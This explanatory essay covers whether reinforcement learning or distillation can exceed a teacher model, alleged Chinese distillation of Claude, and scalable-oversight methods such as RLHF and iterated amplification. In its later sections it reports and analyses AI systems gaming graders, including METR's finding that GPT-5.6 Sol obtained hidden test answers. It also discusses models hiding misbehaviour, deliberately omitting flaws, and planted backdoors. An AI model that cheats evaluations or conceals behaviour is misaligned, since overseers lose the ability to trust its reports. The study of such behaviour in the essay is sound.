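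### Problems with counting solved problems

A model can raise its pass@k score with lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues removed problems that were easy to guess and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest ones left. For five of the six problems they could judge, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. Guessing therefore probably doesn't explain their main result.

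Choosing $k$ is harder, because any language model would eventually write a correct proof given an astronomical number of attempts. A model with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 on a problem will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so pass@256 doesn't separate problems the model cannot solve from those it solves very rarely.

A total can also hide gains on some problems when losses on others cancel them out. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during reinforcement learning, both in the mathematics validation set and in a separate benchmark, but the model lost the ability to solve other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. When training used only the hardest group of problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

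This is a good reply to the claim that a lower total proves nothing was learned. It is weaker evidence of entirely new abilities, because some of the base model's failures were probably bad luck. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt would solve it at least once in 23% of fresh batches of 256 attempts, without further training. The improvement on difficult benchmarks supports the optimists best, because it is measured by totals over all the problems rather than only those the base model had failed.

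A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. Reinforcement learning that makes the same model succeed half the time is valuable, even if nothing in the successful answer is new.

### Longer solutions from familiar steps

A model can be almost certain to fail at a long problem even though it can do every step. Suppose a problem has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so reinforcement learning on that problem alone would be hopeless. But the model can practise the same steps on shorter problems, where it succeeds often enough to receive rewards. If practice raises its success rate to 90% per step, it will solve the 20-step problem 12% of the time.

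*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues, with support from theory and experiments, that reinforcement learning makes the model better at small tasks it can already do, which lets it build longer lines of reasoning that the base model never produced. The paper cites other experiments on artificial tasks, such as the Countdown number game, in which pass@k improved substantially after training. Artificial tasks make it easier to control which skills a model has at the start, but they may not represent ordinary mathematics.

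This partly reconciles the two sides. The steps come from the base model, as Yue's account implies, but the model can still be unable in practice to produce the complete solution. A limit remains if the model can't do one of the steps at all. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result that reinforcement learning often works only if the base model already gives good solutions a reasonable probability. It also describes earlier experiments in which models learned to combine skills from pretraining, but says it remains unclear how far they can learn completely new ones. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the question unresolved and suggests that new behaviour is most likely on problems at the edge of the model's ability.

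Cai and colleagues tried to move that edge with a little help from a teacher. They sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed to solve them. In each of three rounds, they chose ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it couldn't solve in 256. They fine-tuned the model on the teacher's solutions to these 20 problems and then continued with reinforcement learning on a wider set.

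Across five models and three mathematics tests, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while the new method raised it by 9.8 points. Cai and colleagues present this as evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original abilities. The result also suggests that a teacher helped where reinforcement learning would otherwise have had nothing to learn from. The method changed both the choice of practice problems and the source of the solutions, so the gain reflects their combined effect. Cai and colleagues also cite earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled training expanded a model's abilities without this kind of help.

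### Distillation can lose rare solutions too

Yue's contrast between distillation and reinforcement learning does not hold for every form of distillation. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured pass@k before and after on-policy distillation in eight student-teacher pairs. Single-attempt scores rose in all eight. With 128 to 1,024 attempts, depending on the task, scores fell in three of the four mathematics pairs and rose in the other five pairs.

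| Task | Teacher | Student's score with the most attempts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen3-4B-Base after GRPO | 73.3 | 65.4 |
| Mathematics | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 87.5 | 83.5 |
| Mathematics | JustRL-DS-1.5B | 87.5 | 85.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| Programming | Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 52.3 | 70.1 |
| Factual questions | Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning | 29.1 | 38.0 |

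On AIME 2024, the student in the first row gained 7.8 percentage points at pass@1 and lost 16.7 at pass@1024. The test has 30 problems, so the drop at pass@1024 means the student could solve about five fewer problems than before.

Ge and colleagues explain this by working out how a small change in the success rate on one problem affects pass@k. If the rate changes from $p$ to $p + \Delta p$, pass@k changes by approximately

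$$k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\Delta p$$

When a model gets one attempt at each problem, equal changes in its success rate affect its score equally on every problem. When it gets 1,024 attempts, a change counts 368 times as much as it does with one attempt if the model solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, and hardly at all if it solves it once in ten. A student can therefore improve a lot on moderately hard problems and still score lower with 1,024 attempts because of tiny declines on very hard ones.

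They also constructed a case in which this happens even though the teacher is better on every problem. A student that copied such a teacher perfectly would improve at every $k$, but during training, an update that helps on one problem also changes weights that the student uses for others. Ge and colleagues tested the standard method and four variants, including Yang and colleagues' reward extrapolation, on one teacher-student pair in mathematics. Several of the five methods left the student worse off at 1,024 attempts.

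*Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* (ICML 2026) compares reinforcement learning with training on a stronger model's reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning improved results on single attempts more, while distillation more efficiently increased the difficulty of the problems a model could solve in several attempts. The paper's explanation is that distillation trains a model to cover everything the teacher does, while reinforcement learning concentrates it on what works best. Standard on-policy distillation uses reverse KL, which also favours concentration. That could explain some of Ge's losses in mathematics, but not the same method's large gains in programming and factual questions.

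### Where the new behaviour comes from

Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that the debate has focused too much on the training method. They distinguish *elicitation*, which raises the probability of behaviour that a model can already reach, from *creation*, which brings new behaviour within its reach. They count a behaviour as reachable if the model can produce it with a realistic amount of sampling and search.

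The formula behind reward extrapolation gives the optimal policy by multiplying the base model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. Here $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the base model gives the right answer once in 1,000 attempts, the optimal policy gives it 96% of the time. A large improvement on a benchmark can therefore come entirely from elicitation. If the base model is right once in a million attempts, the same formula gives 2.2%, but real training would almost never sample the right answer, so there would be nothing to reward.

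To go further, the training process has to produce attempts that the model would not ordinarily make. A search can save partial solutions that look promising, rewards for intermediate steps can guide the model through a long problem, and tools or experiments can supply information it doesn't have. Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can create abilities when combined with such methods.

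The behaviour cloning loss doesn't depend on where the examples came from. They might be a person's answers, a stronger model's traces or, as in AlphaGo Zero, moves found by search. To test whether reinforcement learning itself is better than fine-tuning, an experimenter would have to give both methods the same verified solutions, but many comparisons give one method extra information.

Li and Liu's position paper reports no experiments, and their distinction depends on how much sampling counts as realistic. A large laboratory can find a solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts, but someone who can run only 100 probably won't. Part of the dispute over reinforcement learning is about where to draw that line. Their argument about data is more useful because it identifies what to look for when a student surpasses its teachers, which is a source of better attempts or a way to distinguish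 good attempts from bad ones.

### Without a stronger model or a verifier

The developer of the world's strongest model has no stronger teacher to copy, so any further progress must come from something else. Reward is one possibility, and it can also produce a teacher, as when developers distil specialists trained by reinforcement learning into one model. But developers also build larger models, collect better pretraining data and pay experts for demonstrations. If they change several of these at once, they can't tell from an improved score how much came from reward. DeepSeek's experiments with one 32-billion-parameter model are more informative, and in them distillation beat reinforcement learning.

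All the language-model evidence for reward in this section comes from tasks whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek expects models trained with reward to surpass people on any task that a verifier can evaluate, however hard people find it. But it found reliable rewards difficult to construct for tasks such as writing. For those tasks, it relied on examples from human annotators and used only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, because a model can learn to exploit a flawed reward. Someone still has to judge the results of such tasks, and more attempts by the model do not help if the judge cannot recognise the best one.

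## Whether companies that distil can overtake those they copy

The developer of the strongest model has no better teacher to copy, but its competitors do. During 2026, American developers accused several Chinese companies of training on huge amounts of their models' output without permission. If copying is limited by the teacher's ability, those companies should get close to the leaders but not pass them unless they also improve their models in some other way. Competition between the two groups is an uncontrolled test of that prediction, because the companies differ in much more than their use of distillation.

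### What the limit predicts

Hindustan Times compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. Some simple arithmetic shows when the comparison holds. Let $F(t)$ be the ability of the leading model in month $t$. A copier needs $d$ months to collect its outputs, train on them and release the result. Copying loses $c$ points of ability, and the copier's own work adds $g$. The copier's ability is then

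$$D(t) = F(t-d) - c + g$$

and it leads only if

$$g > \big[F(t) - F(t-d)\big] + c$$

Suppose the leader gains one point a month, and copying takes four months and loses one point. A company that only copies stays five points behind. If the leader doubles its speed, the copier speeds up too but trails by nine points. If the leader stops, the gap shrinks to one point after four months, and a little original work is enough to close it.

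When $g$ is zero, copying can therefore narrow a gap but can't reverse it. Hindustan Times suggests that a water-skier might not overtake even a slowing boat, a comparison that fits only a company that adds very little of its own. A reader of the newsletter AI Under Heaven preferred the comparison to a car that saves fuel in another car's slipstream before pulling out to pass. Which comparison fits depends on the size of $g$. The leader is also doing original work during those four months.

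Copying alone generally can't produce a lead, but a company that copies one developer's model at programming and another's at mathematics could beat both models on a test that mixes the two subjects. A lead in a single field over every model the company copied would be much better evidence of original work.

### What the companies collected

The accusations began in February, when OpenAI told a committee of Congress about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers, according to a memo quoted by TechInformed. Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave much larger numbers.

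| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 0.4 million |

Alibaba's total is nearly 190 times the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used to train its distilled models, but it counts exchanges, not training samples. A single programming task can take dozens of exchanges, and Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Some of the output may also have been poor. According to Techzine, Claude Fable 5 is deliberately unhelpful when it detects an attempt at distillation.

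Anthropic claims the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it published no figures with that statement. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI. Anthropic competes with these companies, and as CyberScoop noted, it paired its February accusations with a call for stricter chip export controls.

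When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which fits the water-skier comparison. MiniMax evidently wanted the newest model's outputs, though this doesn't show how much it learned from them.

The accused companies have said little in public. CyberScoop could not immediately reach the three named in February, and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about Anthropic's later claims, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique.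 OpenAI itself encouraged customers to distil its models through its service in 2024.

Anthropic describes some uses of Claude that aren't copying. It says that Zhipu had Claude write tasks, tests and solutions and judge other models' answers, and that Alibaba used Claude to develop environments for reinforcement learning. The limit on copying doesn't apply directly to these uses, because a student can earn rewards for solutions that Claude would never have found. A company could therefore rely heavily on Claude and still end up with a better model than Claude.

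### How much of the result comes from copying

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who specialises in training language models, argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation matters less than these accusations imply, and that its importance is falling. He thinks developers mostly use it to start a model's reasoning, during supervised fine-tuning or just before, by training on about a million prompts with good answers. They then generate and filter more data and do a great deal of reinforcement learning, which now accounts for more of the final performance than it used to. Lambert expects copied answers to be most useful when a company enters a new field, such as the physics tested by CritPt, a benchmark on which American developers are far ahead.

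Lambert also doubts that Chinese companies depend on the very strongest models. The teams on two open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, struggled to update their training methods to use stronger teachers, and the best teacher was often an unexpected, smaller model. Lu and Liu's pretraining experiments and Zhan's tests of teachers also suggest that a stronger model is not always a better teacher. Lambert adds that Claude Fable 5 probably came too late to influence Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Earlier Claude models could still have served as teachers, and Anthropic says Alibaba and Zhipu targeted those models.

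Lambert is convincing about where distillation enters the process, but even a small contribution at the start can be essential. Rahman's Llama models could not learn much from weak rewards until they had trained on worked solutions from a stronger model. A company's model might likewise get most of its final score from reinforcement learning that would have failed without a copied starting point.

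If Lambert is right, the companies also have a better chance of overtaking those they copy. When only the starting point comes from another model and most of the improvement comes later, $g$ is large, and the teacher's ability doesn't firmly limit the result.

The companies have done original work. AI Under Heaven credits Chinese developers with leading the world in research on making models more efficient, and gives the example of DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text. Efficiency is especially valuable to a company with few chips because it lets the company do more training with each one. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was also original work.

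Some people in the Chinese AI industry still see imitation as a problem. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has said that Chinese breakthroughs improve existing models without developing the underlying principles. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it closed the gap between imitation and originality.

### ByteDance's ban

Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's creator ByteDance, reportedly told the company's AI division in July 2026 not to distil any models except ByteDance's own. According to a paraphrase in the Chinese outlet LatePost, translated by AI Under Heaven, Zhang said that distillation essentially replicates what Claude can already do, so it could at best keep closing the gap with the leaders and would make it difficult "to truly surpass" them.

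The Information reported a different motive, to avoid angering the White House. Both may be true, but the timing somewhat favours Zhang's explanation. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that Zhang first restricted the practice years before the United States threatened sanctions over it. According to AI Under Heaven, the 2023 policy covered models whose developers keep their weights private, and ByteDance had distilled OpenAI's products before then. American pressure could still explain why Zhang extended the ban in 2026.

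Zhang acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind because it did not use distillation, which supports the claim that copying helps a company catch up. ByteDance has other sources of income, so it can afford to offer weaker models for a while. Zhang's prediction that copying would keep a company in second place is an experienced manager's judgement, and nobody will know for some time whether ByteDance's alternative works better.

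### The measured lag

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the leading models. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla put open models three to six months behind in September, and that Epoch AI later put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

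None of these estimates puts a Chinese company in front, which is consistent with the prediction. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have shown Chinese models behind throughout the past year. But the estimates compare different models on different tasks, so they don't show whether the lag is growing.

A persistent lag is also weak evidence that distillation holds a company back, because a company that copied nothing but had fewer chips would probably trail as well. According to Hindustan Times, each of the American technology giants has more advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined. A shortage of skilled people is a less likely explanation, since more than half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS, the main AI conference, are of Chinese origin, though many may work outside China.

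A comparison of public models can also understate American developers' lead over Chinese companies. Anthropic doesn't offer its Mythos models to the general public and has seen no attempts to distil them, so Chinese companies learn from weaker teachers than the best models American developers have.

Measuring the lag in months can also hide a widening gap. In the earlier example, the copier trailed by five points, or five months of the leader's progress. When the leader doubled its speed, the gap grew to nine points, but that was only four and a half months of progress at the new rate.

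Some test results may describe the wrong model. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed users the answers as if they came from Kimi. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of doing the same with some programming requests. Anyone who tested these models through the companies' own services during that time could have been testing Claude. Researchers can avoid this by downloading the weights and running the models themselves.

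Two forecasts estimate how much further behind Chinese companies would be without distillation. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks the lag could almost double. CafeF's *Anthropic và OpenAI chặn chưng cất dữ liệu* (2026), citing The Information, reports that DeepSeek's researchers internally expect the gap to grow from the current three to six months to about nine months if all access closes. Both forecasts put the value of distillation at a few months of progress, and Chinese companies without it would still be no more than about a year behind.

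### Cutting off the teacher

A change in the lag after the companies lost access to their teachers would be more informative than the lag alone, and labs have begun to restrict that access. According to CafeF, Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences from September. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes new protections, with reasoning traces as a main target, and reports early evidence that distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data. Researchers in the Chinese industry told the technology site 36Kr that data they could once get in one attempt now takes up to ten.

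The lag should grow by several months if distillation is as important as Khan thinks, but much less if Lambert is right that its role is declining. OpenAI's trace experiment also suggests that hiding the exact reasoning has only a modest effect.

Other things changed at the same time. American rules that took effect on 19 November made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it can't get enough chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on a widely used index of model ability, compared with 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model. But the index recently changed its methods, and some of the new tests suit Chinese models less well. Developers may also have trained the models they released this autumn on outputs collected before the restrictions.

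The companies also still have teachers to copy. The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many Chinese developers have turned to Google's models. Others could buy old transcripts from resellers, as Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime did. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and it accepts that its defences may not work for long. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they raise its cost or make the resulting models worse. Access may therefore never be cut off completely enough to test cleanly how these companies would do without a teacher.

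Comparing progress across skills could help separate the effects of chips and copying. A shortage of chips should slow progress in most areas, while a shortage of Claude's outputs should slow it most in the areas the companies targeted, such as programming and the use of software tools. The comparison would be imperfect, because reasoning learned from programming can also improve a model's work in other subjects.

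A company could get a clearer answer by training two copies of the same model, one with Claude's outputs and one without, and giving both the same reinforcement learning. Outsiders will probably have to wait until a distilling company takes a lasting lead in some field over all the models it copied. That would show that its own work had added more than the leaders gained in the meantime, though copying alone would still be limited by the teacher.

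The prediction would be harder to apply if a company copied a model that could do AI research. AI Under Heaven suggests that a company with such a model would never need to copy again, because the model could improve itself. But researchers at Chinese companies told Hindustan Times that self-improvement may depend on sophisticated infrastructure, which a company can't get by collecting another model's answers.

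## Teaching good behaviour where no human can demonstrate it

Developers have to teach a model how to behave as well as how to solve problems, and they began by having people demonstrate good behaviour. This has the same limit as other kinds of copying, because nobody can show the model the right thing to do on a task that is too hard for any available person.

### Learning behaviour from contractors

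A pretrained model has learned to predict text from the internet, which is different from helping its user. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a more helpful model called InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for their ability to spot harmful text. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-3 to reproduce those answers.

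Fine-tuning on human demonstrations works for requests that a contractor can handle well, such as writing a short story or suggesting ideas. But *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) points out that fine-tuning on good summaries doesn't define what makes a summary good. The model learns to do what its demonstrators did without learning what they were trying to achieve.

Suppose a firm asks a model to review a bridge design with a flaw that no engineer would notice. If the model can detect the flaw, it should report it. But engineers demonstrating the task would have approved the design, so a model that copied them exactly would approve it too. Demonstrations from better engineers would help only with flaws that those engineers can find.

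In the next two stages, OpenAI used the contractors as judges. For each of about 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. OpenAI trained a *reward model* to predict their preferences, using the same kind of loss as T-REX, and then used reinforcement learning to train InstructGPT to write answers that the reward model scored highly. About 73% of the time, the contractors preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only on demonstrations. People who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

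The judgements clearly helped, although they also covered more prompts than the demonstrations did. The comparison was with a model trained to imitate the contractors, so it doesn't show that InstructGPT wrote better answers than the contractors themselves.

### When judging is easier

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explains why judgements might take a model further than demonstrations. Demonstrators have to know which actions lead to a good result, while judges only have to recognise a good result. If judging is easier for a given task, people can train a model to do that task even when they can't do it themselves. The paper's example is AlphaGo's "Move 37", which no person would have recommended but which turned the game in the program's favour.

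A simple program can check a formal proof that took years to find, because each line must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The program doesn't need to know how anyone found the proof. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives two everyday examples. A sudoku takes far longer to solve than to check, and a website like Instagram takes engineers years to build, although it's quick to see whether it works. However, visitors can't tell from using the site whether it protects their passwords.

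A long research plan is harder to judge than a proof. The plan's results may not arrive for years, so a reviewer has to predict them, and one wrong assumption among a hundred sound ones can ruin the plan. Waiting for the results would give a more reliable judgement, but a model could learn very little from such slow feedback.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT project, was optimistic about people's ability to judge research. His best evidence came from NeurIPS, the AI conference. Writing a paper for it takes at least 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12, yet two committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees can also agree because they share a mistake. Leike acknowledges that it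 is debatable whether NeurIPS papers advance scientific knowledge.

Leike also accepts that some things are easier to make than to check. Anyone can sign their own name, but it takes skill to tell a real signature from a forgery. He adds that work designed to deceive may be much harder to judge than honest work. For example, someone who controls the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden flaw in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible would probably miss it.

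A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* argued that this problem is built into the training, because a model rewarded for research that looks promising to a reviewer is also rewarded for research that fools the reviewer. Another participant replied that it is very unclear how serious the problem is for AI safety research.

### Depending on the grader

A trainer who replaces demonstrations with judgements no longer needs someone who is better at the task than the model, but does need a competent grader. The grader has to be more reliable when good work is rarer. Suppose that 1% of a model's plans are sound, and that a grader approves 90% of the sound plans and 10% of the unsound ones. Only 8% of the approved plans are sound. For that share to reach 90%, the grader would have to approve just one unsound plan in a thousand.

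InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That may be good enough for making a chatbot more pleasant to use, but a grader that erred about as often as they disagreed would be little help in finding a sound plan when few plans are sound. Training a stronger model on a weak grader's judgements may not solve this either. In the weak-to-strong experiments on predicting which answers people prefer, student models recovered only about 10% of the performance gap between their weak supervisors and strong models trained on correct labels.

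Models can help the grader. In an OpenAI experiment that Leike describes, people found 50% more flaws in a piece of work when a model wrote criticisms of it. A mistake in a long program can be hard to find but easy to confirm once it's pointed out. Leike and colleagues proposed using this kind of help repeatedly, with each trained model helping people judge the next. But confirming the mistakes a model points out doesn't show that there are no others, and the model could deliberately leave some out.

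### Building a better demonstrator

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, suggested a way to keep using demonstrations. In *iterated amplification*, the demonstrator is a person who can consult several copies of the model. The model learns to imitate what they produce together, and the person then works with copies of the improved model. With $H$ for the person and $X_n$ for the model after $n$ rounds, the method is roughly

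$$X_{n+1} = \text{Imitate}\big(\text{Amplify}^{H}(X_n)\big)$$

where $\text{Amplify}^{H}(X_n)$ means the person working with copies of $X_n$. In practice, four processes run at the same time:

1. The person takes a question, asks the model a series of smaller questions, and uses the replies to write an answer.
2. A second network learns to predict the person's part in this, meaning which questions they ask and how they combine the replies.
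3. The second network takes the person's place and answers many more questions with the model's help.
4. The model learns to give those answers directly, without asking any smaller questions.

One of the experiments used a random rule that sends each of 64 items to a new position. The model had to work out where an item would be after up to 63 applications of the rule. To find where item 5 goes after 16 applications, the demonstrator queries the model for where it goes after 8. If the model outputs 23, the demonstrator queries it for where 23 goes after another 8 and returns the result.

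At first the model's replies are random, but the demonstrator can answer the easiest questions without them by looking up single applications of the rule. Once the model has learned to answer those, the demonstrator can use its replies to answer questions roughly twice as long, which the model then learns to answer. The loop resembles AlphaGo Zero's, but it has no final score for checking whether the model is right. The standard for a good answer depends entirely on how the person divides the question and combines the replies.

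Christiano and colleagues tried five tasks of this kind. To save time, they used a simple program instead of a person to divide the questions. The table shows how many times they had to call the program.

| Task | What the model had to work out | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item goes after many applications of a rule | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | The value of a variable that depends on other variables | 6,000 |
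| Union find | The label shared by a connected group of points | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 |

With amplification, the model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as it did when trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. Training on correct answers required tens of millions of them, while amplification required only thousands of examples of how to divide a question. Amplification is therefore promising for tasks that a person can divide but not solve.

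The model was always less accurate than the demonstrator it copied, and such losses can build up. If each answer depends on two simpler ones and copying adds a 1% chance of error each time, only 53% of answers would be right after six levels, assuming errors are independent and never cancel out. In these experiments, the errors stayed small enough for the method to work.

### Whether hard tasks can be divided

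A program divided the tasks in these experiments, so they don't show whether people can divide real ones. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the example of comparing two designs for a public transport system. A person could ask separate copies of the model about cost, reliability and which passengers each design would serve, then decide how much each consideration matters. The division doesn't have to be efficient, because the model can still learn from ten copies working together even if they do only slightly better than one. The copies also don't have the careers and rivalries that get in the way in human organisations.

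Yudkowsky doubted that this would be enough, in a critique that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published with Christiano's replies. He imagined a series of workers who each live for one day, start with arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He asked how such a group could invent an advanced method for training neural networks that none of them had time to understand. They might do it by following an algorithm they didn't understand, but then their good intentions would no longer protect anyone, because none of them could tell whether the algorithm was doing harm.

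Christiano agreed that trustworthy workers could carry out a harmful process without knowing it, and that amplification would fail if they did. He planned to start with models that don't pursue harmful goals, combine them in ways that don't introduce any, and repeat. He thought the dispute was about how far people can divide intellectual work, and suggested settling it with experiments on simple tasks. The five tasks can't settle it, because Christiano and colleagues chose tasks that a program could divide.

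A large group of copies could also spread mistakes. If one copy produces a false but persuasive argument, whoever asked the question may believe the argument and pass it on, and the most persuasive arguments are the most likely to reach the top.

Christiano agreed that even if amplification works, it can do no better than letting the person think for as long as they like, though he expected people with that much time to reach good enough answers. That limit is much higher than what anyone can demonstrate in an afternoon, but it still depends on the person's judgement.

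### Why the limit might be worth keeping

The limit on an ideal copy also makes it safer. It won't sabotage a test, for example, if none of its demonstrators would.

Yudkowsky regards this as the most interesting idea behind amplification, despite his doubts about the rest. He gives the example of asking a model for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It's easy to test whether the program solves the cube, but much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending radio signals. A model trained only to produce a program that solves the cube might produce one that also sends the signals. An exact copy of a trustworthy programmer would leave them out, as the programmer would.

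A model trained on reward has no such protection from a mistaken grader. In the earlier example of elicitation, the optimal policy gave the right answer 96% of the time, although the base model gave it only once in 1,000 attempts. Training can make an answer that fools the grader more common in the same way. The table shows this effect for a model that cheats successfully once in 1,000 attempts before training, with the same penalty for moving away from the original model.

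| Honest attempts that succeed before training | Attempts that cheat after training |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% |

A model gains the most from cheating on tasks it can't yet do honestly, which are also the tasks where a developer most needs something better than demonstrations. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, it penalised the model for moving away from the version trained on demonstrations, to limit how far it could exploit the reward model's mistakes.

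A model may cheat when its grader is easy to fool. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave a set of software tasks to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected partners in June 2026. METR found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In some tasks, the model obtained information about hidden tests or answers instead of solving the problem. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI also acknowledges cheating in its own account of the model.

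METR was trying to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate depended mostly on how METR counted the cheating.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
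| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR normally counts cheating as failure, which would give the model about the same time horizon as Claude Opus 4.6. A grader that missed the cheating would have given it a time horizon more than 20 times as long, though METR doesn't consider either figure reliable. If a developer used that grader in training, it would reward the model for cheating.

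METR observed the behaviour during an evaluation, which doesn't show that reward caused it, and notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. METR took some comfort from how easy the cheating was to see, because this suggests that OpenAI could also detect more dangerous behaviour. METR would be more worried if a future model appeared to misbehave much less, since the model might have learned to hide it. Penalising only the cheating that a grader catches could therefore make the problem worse.

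### Imperfect copies and faster competitors

The safety argument is strongest for an exact copy, which nobody can make. Yudkowsky points out that the kind of imperfection matters: a copy slightly less intelligent than the trustworthy person it imitates would probably be safe, but one that only convinces people it is human could still do anything they can't detect. The bounds on copying errors don't settle whether a copy is safe, because they limit how often it goes wrong on average, and one rare mistake could do great harm.

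He also argues that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. It would be easier to build a program that beats the Go master Shusaku than one that plays so much like him that a scholar couldn't tell the difference. A model that could imitate a person perfectly might therefore be far more intelligent than that person, and dangerous before anyone used it to make other models safe.

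Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible and said that his plan didn't rely on it. He wanted a more capable overseer, such as a person working with copies of the model, to examine the model's reasoning for harmful intentions. He also wanted to search for situations in which the model might behave badly. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the version based on copying *imitative amplification* and includes similar checks by the person and the copies of the model as the model changes. These checks again require a competent grader. For many important tasks, Christiano and colleagues also expected to learn a reward from the amplified person and train the model on that reward instead of on the amplified person's answers, which requires a competent grader too.

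Competition makes it harder for developers to accept the limits of training only on demonstrations. A developer that does so may fall behind one that uses reward, as the Go network trained on human games fell behind the one that taught itself. Yudkowsky thought building a trustworthy system could easily take two years longer than building an unsafe one. Leike and colleagues wanted safe training to cost no more than other methods and work just as well, so that developers would have no reason to avoid it.

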